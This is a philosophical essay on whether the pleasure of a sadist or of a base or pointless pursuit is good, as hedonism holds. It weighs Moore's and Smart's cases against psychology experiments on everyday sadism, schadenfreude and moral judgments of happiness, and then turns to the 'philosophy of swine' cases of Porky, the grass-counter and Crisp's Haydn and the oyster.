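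Playford (2018), in *No, It Isn't*, answers Law with a case in which the act is required. Someone comes across a badly injured animal and ought to kill it to end its suffering. Many people feel that it would be wrong to enjoy the killing, even though the act itself is not wrong and causes no needless pain. Playford takes this to show that we should not judge a pleasure apart from its source. But "we ought not enjoy it" is most naturally a remark about how a person should feel, and we would be uneasy about anyone who enjoyed putting down a horse, so here too the person's character could explain the disapproval.

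We need a case that removes the pleasure without changing the person's character. Chappell (2021) gives one in *Conscientious Sadism*. A crowd of malicious sadists is enjoying the torture of an innocent person, and you can temporarily disable the pleasure centres in all their brains while the torture goes on. The victim would suffer just as much, and the sadists would keep the same dispositions but get no pleasure for a while. Chappell asks whether disabling the pleasure centres would be good, bad or neutral, and is inclined to say that it would be good.

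| What the two cases share or differ in | Is the act wrong? | Is the pain needless? | Does the character differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturer, with and without enjoyment (Fletcher) | Yes, in both | Yes, in both | Yes |
| Dentist, with and without enjoyment (Fletcher) | No | No | Yes |
| Superhero, with and without enjoyment (Law) | No | No | Yes |
| Killing an injured animal, with and without enjoyment (Playford) | No | No | Yes |
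| Crowd, with its pleasure on and off (Chappell) | Yes, in both | Yes, in both | No |

If Chappell's reaction is common, none of Fletcher's three influences explains it well. A hedonist could suggest that we like to see wicked people thwarted and that switching off their fun feels like a small punishment, which may well be part of the explanation.

Chappell then changes the crowd. These sadists are conscientious utilitarians who would much prefer to have the same pleasure without any suffering, and who would each accept torture themselves if it produced more pleasure for the others. Unfortunately they can't have the pleasure any other way. He now leans towards thinking that it would be bad to switch it off. The pleasure and the pain are just as they were, so he suspects that it was malice he minded all along. (A commenter on his post disagrees and thinks that switching it off would be good,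 even obligatory, in this case too.)

He also thinks that the description could fit two sorts of people. Some might have no wish for others to suffer but, through a psychological quirk, get pleasure from watching it. Others might want people to suffer and enjoy it when they do, but refrain from causing suffering out of duty. Chappell regards the first sort as people of good will whose pleasure is perhaps not sadistic, and the second as people with a bad desire, whose satisfaction plausibly has no value. Fletcher doesn't say which sort his dentist is. One could find out by giving the dentist a perfect anaesthetic. If he is delighted to have it, his pleasure was only a quirk. If he uses it out of duty but no longer enjoys the job, he wanted his patients to hurt, and his pleasure is more troubling.

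This is awkward for the effects reply, because both sorts behave equally well. A hedonist can say that wanting others to suffer normally leads to harm, and that we have been conditioned against the desire. But then the desire is what repels us, and the explanation is less about the pleasure. That might suit a hedonist, who could say that the pleasure is good and that we dislike only the desire that comes with it. This response would work if the pleasure can be separated from the desire, but Chappell isn't sure that it can. Without the thought of someone suffering, what remains might be a different pleasure.

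### When the harm is fixed and the delight grows

Moore first replied that taking more delight in the same amount of pain makes things worse. Giving extra weight to pain doesn't help a hedonist answer him, but Smart's appeal to conditioning might.

Suppose that keener sadists ordinarily do more harm, because they look for more victims. Let *h*(*p*) be the harm that experience has taught us to expect from someone who gets an amount *p* of cruel pleasure, and suppose that our gut reaction follows *p* − *h*(*p*), the pleasure minus the expected harm. If we expect three units of harm for every unit of pleasure, our reaction to a pleasure of 10 is 10 − 30 = −20, and our reaction to a pleasure of 60 is 60 − 180 = −120. We will react much worse to the keener torturer even if our underlying values are entirely hedonistic. This happens whenever expected harm grows faster than pleasure.

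The effects reply can explain Moore's judgment in principle, but it has to assume that our reactions ignore his stipulation that the pain is the same in both cases. This isn't far-fetched, because conditioned reactions often ignore such information. One could try to make the information harder to ignore by using a case in which no further harm is possible. Two torturers, one keen and one lukewarm, will both die of heart attacks within the minute. The keen one's last minute still seems worse to most people, or at least no better.

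This doesn't refute the explanation either. If the reaction disappears when we remove the effects, a hedonist will say that the effects were responsible, and if it persists, that conditioning is hard to undo. Because the explanation fits whatever we find when we think about such cases, thinking about them can't support it. The relation between how keen a pleasure is and how much harm it leads to is also only a guess. A torturer who enjoys himself enormously might be satisfied sooner, as hungry people stop eating after a good dinner.

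### Would ordinary pleasures survive?

Smart's explanation, like Conee's, may discredit too much. Food, warmth and company are pleasant and have also kept people alive, so our approval of a pleasant meal might be as conditioned as our dislike of the sadist's pleasure.

Playford illustrates the difficulty with charity. Giving is good, but giving cheerfully seems better, and a hedonist will agree because the cheerfulness is an extra pleasure. Yet cheerful givers probably give more often than grudging ones. By Smart's reasoning, we might like what cheerful giving leads to and mistake that for liking the cheerfulness itself.

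A hedonist can find part of an answer in Smart. He thinks that we confuse disliking a state of mind in itself with disliking its effects when those effects are nearly always bad, whereas the effects of pleasure in general are mixed. His own examples include people who enjoy food too much and get fat, and the whisky connoisseur who has a headache the next morning. People with hangovers can regret the effects of a pleasure without concluding that the pleasure was bad in itself. Because we have had plenty of practice at judging pleasure separately from its results, our favourable view of it is less likely to be a confusion. This is a good point about pleasure as a whole, but it doesn't help with the cheerful giver, whose cheer nearly always does good, and it doesn't show that cruel pleasure has the value we find in other pleasures.

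There is also more direct evidence that pleasure is good. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, argues that a severely painful experience gives the person who has it evidence that it is bad in some way, and that similar considerations support thinking that all pleasant experiences are good in some way. On this view, we learn that pleasure is good by having it, not by noticing that we approve of other people's pleasures. The deluded sadist has this sort of evidence about his delight, and those of us who recoil from it do not. This gives a hedonist a principled reason to keep the judgment that pleasure is good and distrust our judgment against the sadist's pleasure.

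Moore would presumably answer that the sadist is not the best judge. Nobody doubts that his delight seems good to him, but that is part of what makes it so unpleasant. Rachels also allows that the evidence might be outweighed, and Hurka could accept that the pleasure is "good in some way" while still calling it bad on balance.

Smart is inconsistent about what a causal history shows. Earlier in the chapter he grants that many people, probably including his readers, have an intrinsic preference for complex and intellectual pleasures over simple ones. He explains this by natural selection, since human beings owe their survival to intelligence. Yet he doesn't conclude that the preference is a mistake, and accepts it as an ultimate attitude on which people may differ. His only reason for treating revulsion at sadism more harshly is that it might be a confusion. But a preference for poetry might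 be one too, since he has just listed poetry's many useful effects.

### Why Smart and Moore disagree

Moore's and Smart's cases differ slightly. Moore's minds contain nothing but cruelty in its worst form, while Smart describes one being with a false belief and a great delight, and says nothing about the rest of his mind. Readers can easily imagine Moore's minds as monstrous and Smart's sadist as a harmless crank, and some probably give different verdicts for this reason. Moore can't, because he holds in *The Ideal* that cruelty is just as odious when the pain is imaginary, so he would have to call the deluded sadist's universe worse than nothing.

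Moore and Smart disagree more deeply about what such a verdict is. Moore thinks there is a fact about whether the cruel universe is worse than an empty one, and that we can grasp it by reflection. Smart assumes non-cognitivism, the theory that moral judgments express attitudes instead of stating facts. He says he has given up trying to prove utilitarianism and appeals instead to generalized benevolence, a disposition he hopes his readers share to seek happiness for all mankind or perhaps all sentient beings. His verdict on the sadist follows quite naturally from that attitude. Since the sadist is the only sentient being there is, a benevolent onlooker has nobody else to worry about and might as well want him to enjoy himself.

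Smart points out that attitudes can be inconsistent, as "Boo to snakes" is with "Hurrah for reptiles". By the same reasoning, nobody can consistently favor all happiness and oppose the sadist's. But Moore never favored all happiness. He can consistently wish people joy in most things but not in others' agony.

Non-cognitivism also weakens the cheese analogy. Someone who had the shocks as a child dislikes the taste of cheese in itself, even though the dislike has an unfortunate cause. If calling the sadist's pleasure bad in itself just expresses a dislike of that kind, a conditioned person who calls it bad has made no mistake. On Smart's theory, the only people in error are those who think they dislike sadism in itself but really dislike its effects. The analogy is Smart's best argument against Moore, but it works better on Moore's theory than on Smart's, because if there is a fact about the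 pleasure's value, conditioning could easily lead us to get it wrong.

Perhaps this is why he is so mild about it, writing that he does "not feel very moved to argue the point" with anyone who disagrees. He thinks that in all actual cases the harm done by sadism is reason enough to abhor it, so he and Moore would never disagree about what to do. But he also makes the factual claim that the revulsion comes from learned expectations of harm and would weaken without them. Psychologists' experiments on how people judge cruel pleasure might settle that claim, though reflection on imaginary universes can't.

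## Experiments on cruel pleasure and how people judge it

Smart's explanation of our revulsion at the deluded sadist assumes that people who enjoy others' suffering reliably do harm, and that we condemn their enjoyment because of this link. Psychologists can test both claims. Several experiments bear on hedonism, though hardly any were designed with it in mind.

### Muffin, Ike and Tootsie

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tested whether ordinary people who say they enjoy cruelty will act on it. They gave 71 psychology students a questionnaire with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". Each student then chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs, in cups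 labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. The machine made a convincing crunch, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so none were harmed.

About a quarter of the students chose to kill. The odds of choosing to kill roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in sadism score, after adjusting for gender, fear of bugs and three related traits (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism). This estimate is very imprecise because there were so few students, and according to a footnote, the effect was not statistically significant without the adjustments for gender and fear of bugs.

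Afterwards the students rated how happy, excited and aroused they felt. Among students with high sadism scores, those who thought they had killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who had chosen another job. Among students with low scores, the two groups reported similar pleasure. The students picked their own jobs, so the supposed killing may not have caused the pleasure. But if it did, the students who enjoyed it were real-life versions of Smart's deluded sadist, because they enjoyed deaths that never happened.

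Buckels and colleagues then had another 71 students play a reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent. The winner of each round could blast the loser with white noise, but the opponent never did. Sadism scores correlated at .57 with how loud and long the students' blasts were. Some students had to count letters in nonsense text before each blast, and among them sadism correlated at .40 with how often they did so. After allowing for the other traits, the link with this extra work was only marginal (*p* = .08). The researchers wrote in their summary that "only sadists were willing to work" for the chance to hurt someone, which is a much stronger claim than their results support. They also inferred the players' pleasure from behaviour and questionnaires instead of asking how the blasting felt.

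Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, had a much larger sample of 2,255 people across eight studies. Sadism predicted more aggression against both innocent people and people who had provoked the participants, even after allowing for general aggressiveness and impulsivity. More sadistic participants also felt better during the aggression, which accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression. Their pleasure depended on thinking that the victim suffered. They therefore seem to have enjoyed the suffering itself, since someone who simply liked winning or pressing buttons wouldn't care whether the victim suffered.

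More sadistic participants felt worse afterwards. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester compares their anger and sadness to a hangover and suggests, as speculation, that sadists might look for another victim to get rid of it. A hedonist should welcome the finding about mood, because it means that cruel pleasure can have bad effects on the person who enjoys it. The finding also gives some support to Conee's suggestion that malice usually comes with misery, but it doesn't show that the misery grows with the pleasure, which Conee also needs. The participants had just hurt someone, and people who have only enjoyed some bad news may feel quite different.

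### Enjoying harm without doing any

These studies don't show that sadists always do harm, and the link to harmful behavior looks even weaker for people who only enjoy misfortunes they didn't cause.

Parton and Chester (2022) measured sadism and schadenfreude in 322 undergraduates. The best-fitting model treated sadism as one part of a wider disposition to schadenfreude. Sadism was more strongly related to physical aggressiveness and anger than schadenfreude was. So many people seem to enjoy others' misfortunes without being especially inclined to cause them.

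*Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025) asked people to respond to descriptions of harm. When the harm was emotional, scores for everyday sadism correlated at only .13 with positive feelings about it and at .37 with willingness to inflict something similar. For harm in general, the correlations were .22 and .44. A correlation of .44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how willing people say they are to do harm, and people who say on a questionnaire that they would do harm may not actually do it.

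Some of the looseness may come from the questionnaires. Emily Reynolds, a writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, points out that the scales in one study of sadistic tendencies included items about enjoying blood spurts in violent video games and watching mixed martial arts. Many people enjoy both without hurting anyone.

The effects reply also depends on keener cruel pleasure going with greater harm. Otherwise it can't explain why more delight in the same suffering seems worse. The evidence for this link is mixed. The students who killed more bugs did report more pleasure. But *Schadenfreude study finds serious consequences can reduce the pleasure caused another's misfortune* (Dolan, 2016) describes research on 291 people in which ordinary schadenfreude weakened as the consequences for the victim became more serious. Most people will laugh when a pompous colleague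 trips on the stairs, but stop if he breaks his leg. If our gut reactions come from experience of people like this, it is not obvious that we would learn to expect the greatest harm from the greatest delight, though perhaps we learn it from stories about sadists.

Cruel pleasure accompanies harm often enough for people to notice, and a hedonist probably doesn't need a stronger link than that. The claim that we condemn the pleasure because of this association is harder to support.

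### Condemning a bystander

Gromet, Goodwin and Goodman (2016), in *Pleasure From Another's Pain*, tested whether people condemn someone for enjoying harm that somebody else caused. Participants judged observers who took pleasure in serious harm to be both immoral and evil, and were inclined to exclude them socially. They responded more harshly to observers who took direct pleasure in the harm than to those whose pleasure was indirect.

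An observer does no harm, so harm by the observer can't explain the condemnation. Smart and Moore both predict this result. On Smart's account, the condemnation is a conditioned reaction, which should persist when the harm is absent.

Researchers could also separate the effect of pleasure from the effect of malevolent desires. This bears on Chappell's suspicion that malice is what bothers us about a crowd of sadists. If pleasure has an effect of its own, the wish for someone to suffer can't be all that bothers us. But pleasure may still reveal something about a person that a wish alone doesn't. We would think much better of someone who wished a rival ill in a bitter moment and was horrified when it happened than of someone who was thrilled.

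The study doesn't rule out this possibility, because "immoral" and "evil" were judgments about the observers. Fletcher, who thinks character distorts our view of the pleasure, could accept all of these results. A participant could consistently call the observer evil and still think that his enjoyment, taken by itself, was a small good in a bad situation.

If participants had said that the pleasure itself was bad, that wouldn't have settled the matter either, since Bentham would reply that they were wrong. We can't learn from experiments whether he is right, but we can learn something about where the intuition comes from, which matters because Moore and Broad rest their case on it.

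### Hurricanes and revenge

In *Benefiting From Misfortune*, Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman (2012) better separated character from what they were asking about, although they studied desires, not pleasures. In one experiment, 97 people read about Mr Green, a fund manager who buys bonds. In one version, the bonds pay out if an earthquake strikes a poor country; in the other, they pay out if it doesn't. Participants blamed him more when he profited from the earthquake (4.33 versus 2.35 on a nine-point scale), though he had no influence over it.

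The researchers suspected that people objected to Mr Green putting himself in a position to hope for a disaster. So in another version, with 116 participants and a hurricane as the disaster, some read that he was only hedging, and that his firm would make the same money whether or not the hurricane came. The extra blame disappeared. Participants also said how much he had affected what would happen to the country, and their answers did not depend on which bonds he had bought. The blame therefore apparently did not come from a half-belief that he could cause a storm.

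In the cleverest version, he bought the bonds and sold them the next day to raise cash. Participants thought worse of his character if he had bet on disaster, but they blamed him more only for buying the bonds, not for selling them. Since the same man did both, their low opinion of him can't have made them blame him more for everything he did. This is a problem for the view that judgments of character affect all other judgments, though Fletcher might say that they affect judgments of feelings differently from judgments of trades.

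*Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?* (Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer, 2024) uses cases closer to Fletcher's pair of tortures. In the first experiment, 986 Polish students read about someone whose romantic partner had betrayed them. The victim either took revenge or didn't, and felt either good or bad immediately afterwards. Students condemned avengers who felt good more than avengers who felt bad, but they condemned victims who hadn't taken revenge less when those victims felt good. Both differences were small, about a third of a standard deviation.

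This reversal is awkward for a simple hedonist account of what people value, since the same good feeling counts against one victim and in favour of the other. But the reversal didn't hold up very well. Among 213 American adults, feeling good about revenge made the avenger seem more competent, but it made no difference to how moral the avenger seemed or how much people condemned the act. Among another 530 Polish students, condemnation of the act was identical whether the avenger felt good or bad (4.48 out of 7 in both groups), but avengers who felt good were rated slightly lower on moral character (2.23 against 2.47). Any effect in this last experiment was therefore on judgments of the person, as Fletcher would expect.

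The comparison also doesn't isolate how people respond to pleasure, because avengers who feel bad are likely to seem remorseful. People may have judged those avengers better for their remorse, rather than judging the others worse for their pleasure. To match Fletcher's pair, the comparison would have to be between avengers who feel pleasure and avengers who feel nothing.

Giner-Sorolla and Chapman (2016), in *Beyond Purity*, found that disgust responds to information about someone's moral character, even when the offence is one of harm, while anger responds to information about actions and their consequences. If we feel disgust towards the deluded sadist, as Smart's comparison with cheese suggests, we may be reacting to what sort of person he is.

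### Is the happy sadist happy?

Many people might not even agree with Smart that the deluded sadist is happy. In a 2011 study by Jonathan Phillips and others, participants read about a woman who felt good, rarely felt bad and was very satisfied with her life. They tended to agree that she was happy if her life was morally good, and to disagree if it was morally bad. The difference was very large (1.6 standard deviations).

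In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017) looked for the reason for this effect. In one experiment they tested academics as well as the general public, and found that happiness researchers show the effect too. It was smaller this time (0.66 standard deviations), and most people still agreed that the immoral characters were happy, though less firmly.

In another experiment, 203 people read about characters such as a nurse or a janitor, all with the same pleasant feelings. Some rated whether the character "is happy" and others whether the character "feels good", on a scale from 1 to 7:

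| Statement | Morally good life | Morally bad life |
|---|---|---|
| "is happy" | 6.59 | 5.87 |
| "feels good" | 6.60 | 6.57 |

So people accept that the bad characters feel good, but are more reluctant to call this happiness. This fits Smart's view that "happy" partly expresses approval, and it means that someone who balks at calling the sadist happy may still accept that he feels pleasure.

However, the effect isn't simply that people refuse to call bad people happy. Participants rated a violent white supremacist as happier than a shallow man who lied and used people to get ahead (5.74 against 5.23). Phillips and colleagues suggest that the white supremacist's life might seem more meaningful, but they don't test this. The vignettes also describe people who live badly and feel good, not necessarily people who enjoy someone's suffering. A thieving janitor, for example, might get most of his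 enjoyment from fishing.

### A direct test

None of these experiments tests Smart's explanation, because that would require both varying how often a pleasure leads to harm and asking participants to judge the pleasure rather than the person.

An experiment could use invented creatures, about which nobody has any prior experience. Participants watch several dozen short episodes in which the creatures enjoy either coloured lights or another creature's pain. For half the participants, further harm follows the enjoyment in nine episodes out of ten, and for the other half in one out of ten. In the test case, a creature is alone on its planet with a minute to live. It enjoys what it falsely believes it can see, which is either the lights or another creature in pain. A device can switch off its enjoyment for that minute without changing anything else about it. Participants say whether leaving the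 enjoyment on would be better, worse or neither, and they rate the creature's character separately.

| What the creature enjoys | How often harm followed | Smart's prediction | Moore's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Usually | Seems bad | Seems fine |
| Lights | Rarely | Seems fine | Seems fine |
| Another's pain | Usually | Seems bad | Seems bad |
| Another's pain | Rarely | Seems less bad | Seems bad |

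Adults would bring a lifetime of learning about cruelty to the last case, so if it still seemed bad, Smart could say that an hour in a laboratory was not enough to undo that learning. The lights that usually lead to harm are more informative. If participants come to think that enjoying them is bad in itself, even when no harm can follow, then people do make the mistake that Smart describes. If they still think that the enjoyment is fine and only its results are bad, then association with harm is not enough to explain why cruel pleasure repels us, unless the training was too short.

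A test of Fletcher's explanation would need different stories, in which the pain is either necessary or needless and the act is either right or wrong. The same person would either enjoy the pain or have the enjoyment temporarily blocked, as in Chappell's example, so that the person's character stays the same. If Fletcher is right, people should not mind the enjoyment when the pain is necessary and the act is right.

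A questionnaire would be a much simpler test of Smart's explanation. If Smart is right, the people who think it most dangerous to enjoy others' misfortunes should also be the most inclined to call a harmless case of such enjoyment bad in itself.

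## Arguments from pleasure in degrading or pointless things

Smart explains our dislike of cruel pleasure by the harm that cruel people do. This explanation doesn't apply to a man who enjoys counting blades of grass, because he harms nobody and nobody expects him to. If the man's pleasure still seems worth less than an equal pleasure in music, a hedonist needs another explanation.

Mill reports that critics called hedonism a doctrine worthy only of swine, and philosophers still call this the "philosophy of swine" objection. Dietz (2021) states it in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*: if hedonism is true, someone might benefit as much from enjoying bestiality or "the mindless game of pushpin" as from enjoying something more refined. But bestiality disgusts people and push-pin doesn't, so we may have different reasons for looking down on them.

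### Crockery, pigs and stones

In "Intrinsic Value", the last chapter of *Ethics* (1912), Moore compares a drunkard who is "intensely pleased with breaking crockery" with a man who is appreciating everything exquisite in *King Lear*. He supposes that both feel the same amount of pleasure. The proportionality claim implies that their states of mind are equally worth having. Moore thinks this is absurd, though he admits that nobody can prove it either way.

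The comparison is imperfect because the drunkard is smashing plates that presumably belong to someone, and he will feel awful in the morning. *King Lear* is also an odd thing to take pleasure in. Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, cites the philosopher Aaron Smuts on an episode of Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage* in which a husband shows his wife a photograph of his mistress. Smuts wanted the experience of watching it but found no pleasure in it. If *Lear* is like that, some of our preference for it may have nothing to do with pleasure. That would count against the claim that pleasure is the only good, but it would leave open whether equal pleasures are equally good.

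Moore had already used a harsher example against Sidgwick in *Principia Ethica*. He asks us to imagine a heaven with no contemplation of beauty and no personal affections, where people get the greatest possible pleasure from "a perpetual indulgence in bestiality", by which he may mean brutish sensuality in general. Sidgwick would have to say that all human effort should go towards reaching this heaven. He could not object that refined pleasures lead to more pleasure later, because in Moore's story they lead to this heaven.

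Feldman's version involves one person, Porky. Bramble (2016), quoting Feldman in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, describes Porky as a human being who spends all his time in a pigsty "engaging in the most obscene sexual activities imaginable". Porky enjoys this greatly for many years. He has no human friends, no other pleasures and no interesting knowledge, but he is never injured, ill, lonely or bored.

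The grass-counter comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999). The man is intelligent and makes a living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but his only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls thought that a person's good depends on which plan of life would be rational for that person, and he accepted that if this man could enjoy nothing else, counting grass would be central to his good. He did not intend the example as an objection to hedonism.

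Richard Taylor, in *Good and Evil* (1970), rewrote the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever, though it rolled back down each time. In Taylor's version the gods relent a little and give him an overwhelming desire to roll stones. Taylor wanted to know whether such a life could have meaning, and wanting to do something doesn't guarantee enjoying it. But suppose that one Sisyphus enjoys rolling his stone, while another does exactly the same and feels nothing. It is hard to believe that the enjoyment makes the first one's eternity no better. Some people will object that the gods have tampered with his mind, but that objection would hardly apply if he had always enjoyed rolling stones.

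| Case | What we compare it with | Claim it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Drunkard breaking crockery (Moore) | Equal pleasure in *King Lear* | Proportionality |
| Bestial heaven (Moore) | Less pleasure, with beauty and affection | Sole-good, proportionality |
| Porky (Feldman) | An ordinary human life with less pleasure | Sole-good, proportionality |
| Grass-counter (Rawls) | A life with wider interests | Sole-good, proportionality |
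| Sisyphus (Taylor) | The same stone-rolling without enjoyment | Universal |

Of these cases, the Sisyphus case is the only one in which the enjoyment changes while the circumstances stay the same. It is therefore the best evidence about whether a pointless pleasure is good at all, and it favours hedonism.

### Taking away the disgust

Law mentions a woman who said that she enjoyed her work in hard-core pornographic films, a pleasure that many people think degrading. Brian Hill, who directed a documentary about such performers, had felt certain that she couldn't enjoy it, but he found no unhappy childhood and no sense of humiliation. He then wondered what the work was doing to her, "even if she says that she's having fun". He may have been right to worry, but he seems to have been sure that something was wrong before he had any idea what it was, as people often are when they feel disgust.

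We can test how much disgust affects our judgment of Porky's life by imagining that he counts grass instead, for the same number of years, with the same pleasure and the same lack of friends and knowledge. His life still looks poor, so disgust can't be the only reason we thought so. But few people would now say that his pleasure is *bad*. Moore says that, according to common sense, the lowest sexual enjoyments are positively bad, even though they may be the most pleasant states we ever experience. People in 1903, when he was writing, also condemned much sex that most of his readers today would think harmless.

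Our reaction to Porky may be partly disgust and partly concern for the pigs, which cannot consent and may not like what he does. To the extent that this concern explains our reaction, his case belongs with the cruel ones, and the effects reply applies. If the pigs don't mind, a critic who calls his pleasure bad has to explain why our disgust is good evidence that it is.

### Better uses of the time

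A hedonist cannot criticize a harmless pleasure for having bad effects. At most, they can object that the person could have spent the time better, which is a much weaker complaint.

Some pleasures seem worthless because they take up time that could be better spent. Bramble thinks that watching the same silly sitcom over and over seems a waste of time, even if one laughs just as much each time. But people usually call something a waste of time because there is something better to do. If a hospital patient who is too ill to read laughs at an episode for the tenth time, nobody thinks she is wasting her afternoon.

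Smart argues that a push-pin player is likely to get bored, while someone who enjoys poetry will probably enjoy it for life. He also describes two brothers. One is easy-going and enjoys himself hugely. The other is ambitious and discontented, but he discovers a remedy for a disease that lets countless easy-going people live contentedly. A hedonist can prefer the ambitious brother's life because of its benefits to others. Similarly, if an hour of push-pin and an hour of poetry each give 10 units of pleasure, but the poetry leads to another 5 later, the poetry is worth 15 in total, although neither hour is better in itself.

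This does not address Moore's comparison, which concerns only the two states of mind. If the drunkard and the man absorbed in *Lear* both died in their sleep that night, neither evening would lead to anything, yet most people who preferred the evening with *Lear* would still prefer it.

Smart isn't entirely satisfied with his own defence. If a contented sheep is as good, strictly in itself and at a particular moment, as a contented philosopher, then ideally there should be just enough people to look after millions of placid sheep. The same reasoning seems to extend to fish and beetles. Smart finds this hard to accept. He suggests that mere contentment, the absence of unsatisfied desires, may be less than pleasure, which also requires some satisfied ones. But he sees that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because a dog may want to find rats as intensely as a philosopher wants to understand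 the universe.

Smart's hardest case comes from experiments in which the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains. Some rats pressed a lever for hours to stimulate themselves and neglected their food. Smart imagines people doing the same after work, with one electrode for the pleasure of sex, another for eating and another for drinking. He stipulates that they do their full share of work and suffer no after-effects, and that medicine and agriculture are so advanced that nobody falls ill or starves. By a hedonist's standards, they then have nothing better to do with their evenings. Smart says that a pure hedonist would have to call this a satisfactory society, and he concedes that the appeal to later pleasures might fail in such a society.

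Smart offers one reason to distrust our reluctance to have the electrodes. We might be perfectly contented once we had them, but we are not contented now at the prospect. How we feel about something beforehand can easily differ from how we feel when it happens. Smart once hung above a chasm in a cable car, fervently wishing that he had never got in, but he would have been annoyed beforehand if someone had refused to sell him a ticket. Our dislike of the electrodes may therefore reflect only what we want now, such as to write a book or get into the cricket team.

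### Pleasure we don't notice

A hedonist could also say that the finer pleasures are better because they contain more pleasure than they seem to. Bramble notes that calling a pleasure intense might mean either that it is hard to miss or that it is highly pleasurable. He thinks that an orgasm is certainly hard to miss, but that we may notice everything in it, whereas with love, learning and art we may notice only "the tip of the phenomenological iceberg".

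He gives three reasons. Bodily pleasures usually have a location in the body, while other pleasures permeate all of one's experience. Bodily pleasures also tend to come on suddenly, while the pleasure of a friendship or a novel builds slowly. And people who enjoy a novel are thinking about the novel, not about their enjoyment.

These are good reasons to think we could overlook some of the pleasure in reading, but they don't show how much we overlook, and Porky is supposed to be enjoying himself a great deal. Bramble's suggestion also can't defend the proportionality claim against Moore's drunkard, because Moore stipulates that the amounts of pleasure are equal, including any hidden pleasure. It might explain why readers find that stipulation hard to keep to, since perhaps we can't help imagining that the man watching *Lear* is enjoying himself more.

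The grass-counter's pleasure is a harder case for Bramble. It has no specific location in his body, it presumably builds up as he works across the lawn, and he is thinking about grass. So it could also be an iceberg by all three of Bramble's tests. If we still rank it below the pleasure of a symphony, the reason can't be that it is easier to notice.

One could instead hold, as Mill did, that some pleasant feelings count for more than others that are equally pleasant. Bramble finds this view coherent but "pretty unsatisfying" unless someone can explain what makes those feelings special.

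### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, attributes hedonism's decline partly to the swine objection and wants philosophers to take hedonism more seriously. He also devised what may be the hardest version of the objection. In it, you are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on earth. An angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77, or the life of an oyster, which will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you choose Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

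Suppose that Haydn gets 100 units of pleasure a year, for a total of 77 × 100 = 7,700. If the oyster gets *r* units a year, it draws level after 7,700/*r* years and is ahead from then on. The units are only illustrative, but some such number exists for any *r* above zero:

| Oyster's pleasure per year | Years needed to match Haydn |
|---|---|
| 50 | 154 |
| 1 | 7,700 |
| 0.01 | 770,000 |
| 0.0001 | 77,000,000 |

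So a hedonist who simply adds up pleasure must advise the soul to choose the oyster's life if it is long enough. People doubt that any amount of the oyster's pleasure could be better than Haydn's life, though hardly anyone thinks the pleasure is worthless, let alone bad.

The oyster example goes back to Plato's *Philebus*, in a passage Moore quotes at length. Protarchus says that he would need nothing else if he always had the greatest pleasures. Socrates asks him to imagine such a life without intelligence, memory or true opinion. He would not remember past pleasures, expect future ones, or even know that he was pleased now. Socrates calls this the life of an oyster, and Protarchus has no answer. Socrates removes everything except pleasure, however great, whereas Crisp's oyster has very little pleasure at any time but lives long enough to make up for it.

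Crisp answers his own puzzle by suggesting that the oyster's life becomes more enjoyable as it gets longer, but perhaps never as enjoyable as Haydn's. Van der Deijl finds this deeply confusing. Two moments that feel the same contain the same amount of pleasure, so a constant stream of pleasure must eventually exceed any finite total. The oyster's total could stay below some limit only if later years counted for less. For example, if the first year were worth 0.01 units and each later year were worth 99.9 per cent of the year before, the total could never exceed 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 10 units. But a hedonist has no obvious reason to discount a year because of the years before it.

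Crisp can escape this argument if the two lives can't be measured on the same scale. Perhaps no amount of drunken floating adds up to an hour of composing, just as no number of short lines adds up to an area. But there could be a long series of pleasures, from the oyster's to Haydn's, in which each is only slightly better than the one before. If no amount of the oyster's pleasure can outweigh Haydn's, then the series must contain a pleasure that no amount of the one just before it can outweigh. It is hard to believe that such a small improvement could matter so much.

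Other hedonists accept that enough pleasure of a single sort can add up to a very good life, and they explain away the intuition that it can't. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, suggests that we unconsciously limit how good we think a life can be when all its pleasures are of the same sort. We do this because monotony is usually unpleasant, and anyone floating drunk in a bath will eventually want to get out and sober up. We may be unable to grasp that the oyster will never want a change.

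This is plausible, and so is the related suspicion that nobody can really imagine 770,000 years, but neither is likely to be the whole explanation. At 50 units a year the oyster needs only 154 years, which is easy enough to imagine, and many people would probably still choose Haydn. To remove the monotony, we could divide the 770,000 years among about 281 million oysters, giving each one pleasant day without changing the total. I think most people would still hesitate to call this as good as Haydn's life, although the question is now how good the world is, no longer what is best for one individual.

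### More of the same

Bramble rejects the arithmetic because he holds that a purely repeated pleasure, one that feels no different from earlier ones, adds nothing in itself to how well a person's life goes. On this view, the oyster gains only at the beginning, however long it lives. Porky soon runs out of new pleasures too, whereas each friendship, novel or branch of mathematics feels different from the last.

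Heathwood objects that Porky could vary his routine with new acts, farms and scenery, other animals, and drugs. Bramble replies that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same pleasures, since Porky takes no interest in the scenery or in the pigs as individuals. That may be true of Porky, but a person could spend a lifetime on thousands of different trivial puzzles, each with its own small surprise. If that life also seems poor, the reason isn't a lack of novelty.

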